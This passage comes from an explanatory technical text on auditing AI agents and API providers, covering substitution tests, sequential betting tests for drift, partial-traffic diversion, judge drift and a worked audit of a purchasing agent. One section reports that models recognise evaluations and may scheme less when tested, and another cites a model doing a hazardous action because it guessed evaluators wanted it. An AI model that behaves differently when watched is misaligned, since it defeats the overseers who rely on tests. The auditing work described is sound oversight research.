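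With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been watermarked or quantised (stored with less precise numbers to save money), though it was much weaker against the mildest quantisation. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported that the test's power against quantised versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to the false-alarm rate of 5%. It also found that differences in serving software produced large distances between genuine copies of the same model.

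An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can use the rank test that *DiFR* (2025) describes. She looks up where each of the service's replies ranks under the trusted copy's probabilities. If the service and the trusted copy have the same distribution, all ranks are equally likely.

Log-probabilities make the check far cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate from call to call, so the method compares averages. It could detect a single step of further training, and checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents. Over more than four months, they watched 189 services and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to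 give details.

This kind of alarm does not show whether the weights or the hardware changed, or whether the change is harmless or dangerous. The auditor can use it to decide when to repeat the full audit.

### Checking continuously

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that an auditor who repeats an ordinary test every day will eventually get a false alarm. If the daily tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 79%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, applied a common monitoring test after every new observation and got false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

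Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the agent has changed. In each round she gives the same prompt to the audited version and the current one, and a program scores both replies. She multiplies her stake by

1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)

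where φ is a function that she chose before seeing the round, with values between −½ and ½. If the two versions have the same distribution of scores, the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair. A theorem called Ville's inequality says that a stake of 1 in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. She can therefore look at her stake after every round, for as long as she likes, and raise the alarm when it reaches 20.

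Suppose φ is 0.4 when the purchasing agent asks first and −0.4 when it buys unasked. Her stake is multiplied by 1.8 when only the new version buys unasked and by 0.2 when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the rate of buying unasked has risen from 1% to 20%, the logarithm of her stake grows by about 0.10 per round on average. It has to grow by log 20, or about 3.0, to raise the alarm, which typically takes about 29 purchases.

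Richter and colleagues train a small network to choose φ from the earlier rounds. The auditor can also tolerate a small change of size d by dividing every multiplier by e^d. In their main experiment, they removed the safety training from three small models and compared toxicity scores. For the altered versions of Llama 3 that were closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases within 2,000 samples, with false alarms below 5%. The test can detect only changes in what the score measures, so it misses any change that leaves the agent's toxicity the same.

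### When only some of the answers change

A provider may also divert only part of the traffic. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, consider a service that sends a fraction ε of queries to a cheaper model, so its replies follow the mixture

(1 − ε) × advertised model + ε × substitute

The IRIS method prompts the service for random numbers or strings, because every model's supposedly random output has its own biases. The number of queries needed depends on how much the substitute's answers differ from those of the model it replaced.

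Suppose the substitute often gives answers that the advertised model almost never gives, and let q be the probability that it does. The probability that m queries produce no such answer is (1 − εq)^m, so about (log 20)/(εq) queries give a 95% chance of catching the substitution. The number of queries needed is of order 1/ε, and is about 60 when ε is 5% and q is 1. The numbers measured on commercial models were roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 for ε of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.

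If both models give the same answers at slightly different rates, no single answer can prove substitution, and the auditor needs on the order of 1/ε² queries to detect that a fraction ε is being diverted. Suppose the advertised model answers "heads" 50% of the time and the substitute 60%. Diverting 5% of queries to the substitute raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.5%. The auditor needs about 108,000 queries to detect that change with a 5% chance of each kind of error. If the provider diverts 10%, she needs about 27,000.

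Zhang and colleagues also mixed real replies from 17 commercial models to imitate a service that diverts 30% of its queries. With 80 queries, IRIS detected the diversion 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. These figures cover the 218 of 272 model pairs that were distinct enough to audit. Many of the other 54 pairs consisted of closely related models.

The theory assumes that each query has the same independent chance of diversion, but a provider that diverts only long tasks might never divert a request for a random number. Even when the number of queries needed grows only as 1/ε, finding a change that affects one query in a million takes about three million queries.

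### When the agent recognises a test

Suppose an agent has one outcome distribution when it believes it is being tested and another in ordinary use. The auditor samples only from the first. Two agents with the same distribution under test will give her the same data and density ratios, so no estimator can distinguish them, however much they differ in ordinary use. Exact log-probabilities don't help, because they are also conditional on the test prompt.

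Mixing test-like and realistic situations does not solve the problem if the auditor reports only the average. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two agents. The first always behaves well in test-like situations and never in realistic ones, while the second behaves well half the time in both, so both average 50%. They also show how a safety threshold can fail. If an agent schemes in 5% of tests and testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the agent seems to meet a 10% limit but schemes 25% of the time in use.

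Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, they would rank the pair correctly 76% to 89% of the time, and newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed tasks, and in 41% to 51% of samples in tests by the evaluator Apollo Research, depending on reasoning effort. These rates of written awareness are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

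How evaluation awareness affects behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness changed its behaviour, in different directions for different models. It also cites one in which adding or removing reasoning about being evaluated made little difference. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But in one episode a model reasoned that the evaluators probably wanted it to do a hazardous pour, and did it.

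An auditor could still draw a weaker conclusion if she showed that the agent did not recognise some of her runs as tests. If it failed to recognise half of 10,000 runs, and behaved in those as it does in use, then seeing no disaster would support an upper bound of 3/5,000 on the probability of disaster, instead of 3/10,000. At present she has no reliable way to show this, because the absence of any mention of a test in the agent's reasoning is only weak evidence that it didn't recognise one. Making the tests more realistic helps until the agent learns to recognise the new ones. If developers train on the tests, the results become poor evidence because the agent has been optimised to pass them, as it would be with a discriminator used in training.

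The more dependable remedy is to record outcomes in real use, with a monitor that can stop dangerous actions. Some conclusions from tests also hold even if the agent recognises that it is being tested. If the agent empties an account in a test, the auditor knows that it can do so. An upper bound on the probability of a behaviour in the test also applies to ordinary use if the auditor has good reason to think that the test makes the behaviour more likely.

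### Correct records and the right target

Often another model, the judge, assigns outcomes to categories, and its provider may update it too. Li separates changes in the judge from changes in the agent with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have labelled. The current judge rescores these items at regular intervals, and a second betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. A change in the agent cannot affect the anchor items, so a growing gap must come from the judge. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 trials with a silent version update, and in 110 of 120 trials with stricter scoring instructions.

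A judge that never changes can still be wrong. If it misses half of all forbidden events, the 3/N limit becomes 6/N. The auditor can estimate the miss rate by planting known violations among the records, although planted violations may be easier to spot than the agent's own.

Comparing π with p* cannot reveal an error in p*. Suppose the designer of the purchasing agent meant to let it buy cheap groceries without permission, but specified only that 1% of purchases could skip permission. An agent that skips permission for the most expensive 1% of purchases matches this target perfectly. Before the audit, the designer should draw outcomes from p*, show them to the people whose wishes p* is supposed to express, and calculate the probability under p* of any event they fear. A sample of ordinary size will reveal common mistakes in the target, but finding rare ones requires the methods for rare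 events.

### A worked audit

An auditor tests version 3.2 of the purchasing agent in a simulator, running it once on each of 10,000 requests drawn at random from September's traffic. A program sorts the final results into 20 categories, such as "bought after asking" and "found nothing suitable". Three commands are forbidden: deleting the purchase records, switching off the spending limit and exporting the owner's card details.

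The target is an approved model whose software blocks these three commands and rescales the remaining probabilities. The auditor can therefore compute exact log-probabilities for whole transcripts under both agent and target, and the simulator's probabilities cancel in the difference. The developer has run the target ten million times to measure its category rates. She allows a 1% chance of error for each of four calculations, so all four hold together with at least 95% confidence.

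The observed category frequencies have a TV of 0.031 from the target's. With k = 20 and N = 10,000, the TV between the agent's observed and true frequencies averages at most ½√((k − 1)/N), or 0.022. It exceeds this bound by more than √(log 100/(2N)), or 0.015, in at most 1% of audits. The same calculation for the target's ten million runs adds 0.001. The true TV over the categories is therefore at most 0.031 + 0.022 + 0.015 + 0.001, or about 0.07. An agent that matched the target exactly would have an observed TV of about 0.017 or less on average and would very rarely reach 0.031, so the agent's category rates probably differ a little from the target's.

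**Forbidden events.** None of the three forbidden events occurred in her 10,000 runs. She treats "any of the three" as one event, and with 99% confidence its probability is at most log 100/10,000, or 0.046%. She also uses the log-probabilities to add up the chance of a forbidden command at every step of every run, which gives an estimate of two in a million per run. She reports this only as an estimate because the agent may reach rare situations, absent from her sample, in which a forbidden command is likely.

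**Full transcripts.** She estimates the TV from the density ratios of whole transcripts, as Price and colleagues do. The estimate is 0.34, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.016, so the TV lies between 0.32 and 0.36. The agent clearly differs from its target, mostly within the categories. The difference may be in wording or in something the categories leave out. To find out, she should read the transcripts with the largest ratios. Some of the difference may also come from the serving software, which can change the distribution even with the same weights.

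The target gives the forbidden commands zero probability and the agent gives them a little, so the agent-to-target KL is infinite. She can still estimate the KL for permitted transcripts. Their log-ratios average 0.39 nats with a standard deviation of 0.88, so the standard error is 0.009. A TV of at least 0.32 implies, by Pinsker's inequality, that this KL is at least 0.2 nats. She has no upper bound on it, because one very unlikely transcript that she never saw could add a whole nat.

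She could have got an upper bound if the agent's software had blocked the three commands and kept π/p* below e^5 for every transcript. She could then have counted any log-ratio below −5 as −5, which can only raise the average. All the values would lie between −5 and 5, so Hoeffding's inequality would add a margin of 0.15 nats. With the same average, she could have claimed with 99% confidence that the KL was at most 0.54 nats.

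She writes the claim as follows:

> In this simulator, on requests like September's, version 3.2 produces the 20 categories at rates within a TV of 0.07 of the target's. It issues a forbidden command in at most 0.046% of runs. Its full transcripts have a TV of 0.32 to 0.36 from the target's. These statements hold together with at least 95% confidence. The agent-to-target KL is infinite, because the target excludes commands that the agent can issue. For permitted transcripts the estimated KL is 0.39 nats, with no upper bound.
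>
> The claim extends to the agent in use only if:
>
> - no run influenced another
> - users' requests, and the way shops and other services respond, stay like those in the test
> - the provider keeps serving version 3.2 with the same settings
> - the agent behaves in use as it did in the simulator, whether or not it recognised the test
> - the program that recorded categories and forbidden commands made no errors
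> - the target and the list of forbidden commands express what the owner wants

She can support most of these conditions with evidence, such as weekly identity test results for the third. She has little evidence for the fourth beyond the absence of suspicious remarks in the agent's reasoning. Even if all six hold, an agent that makes a million purchases a month could issue forbidden commands in up to 460 of them without contradicting the claim.
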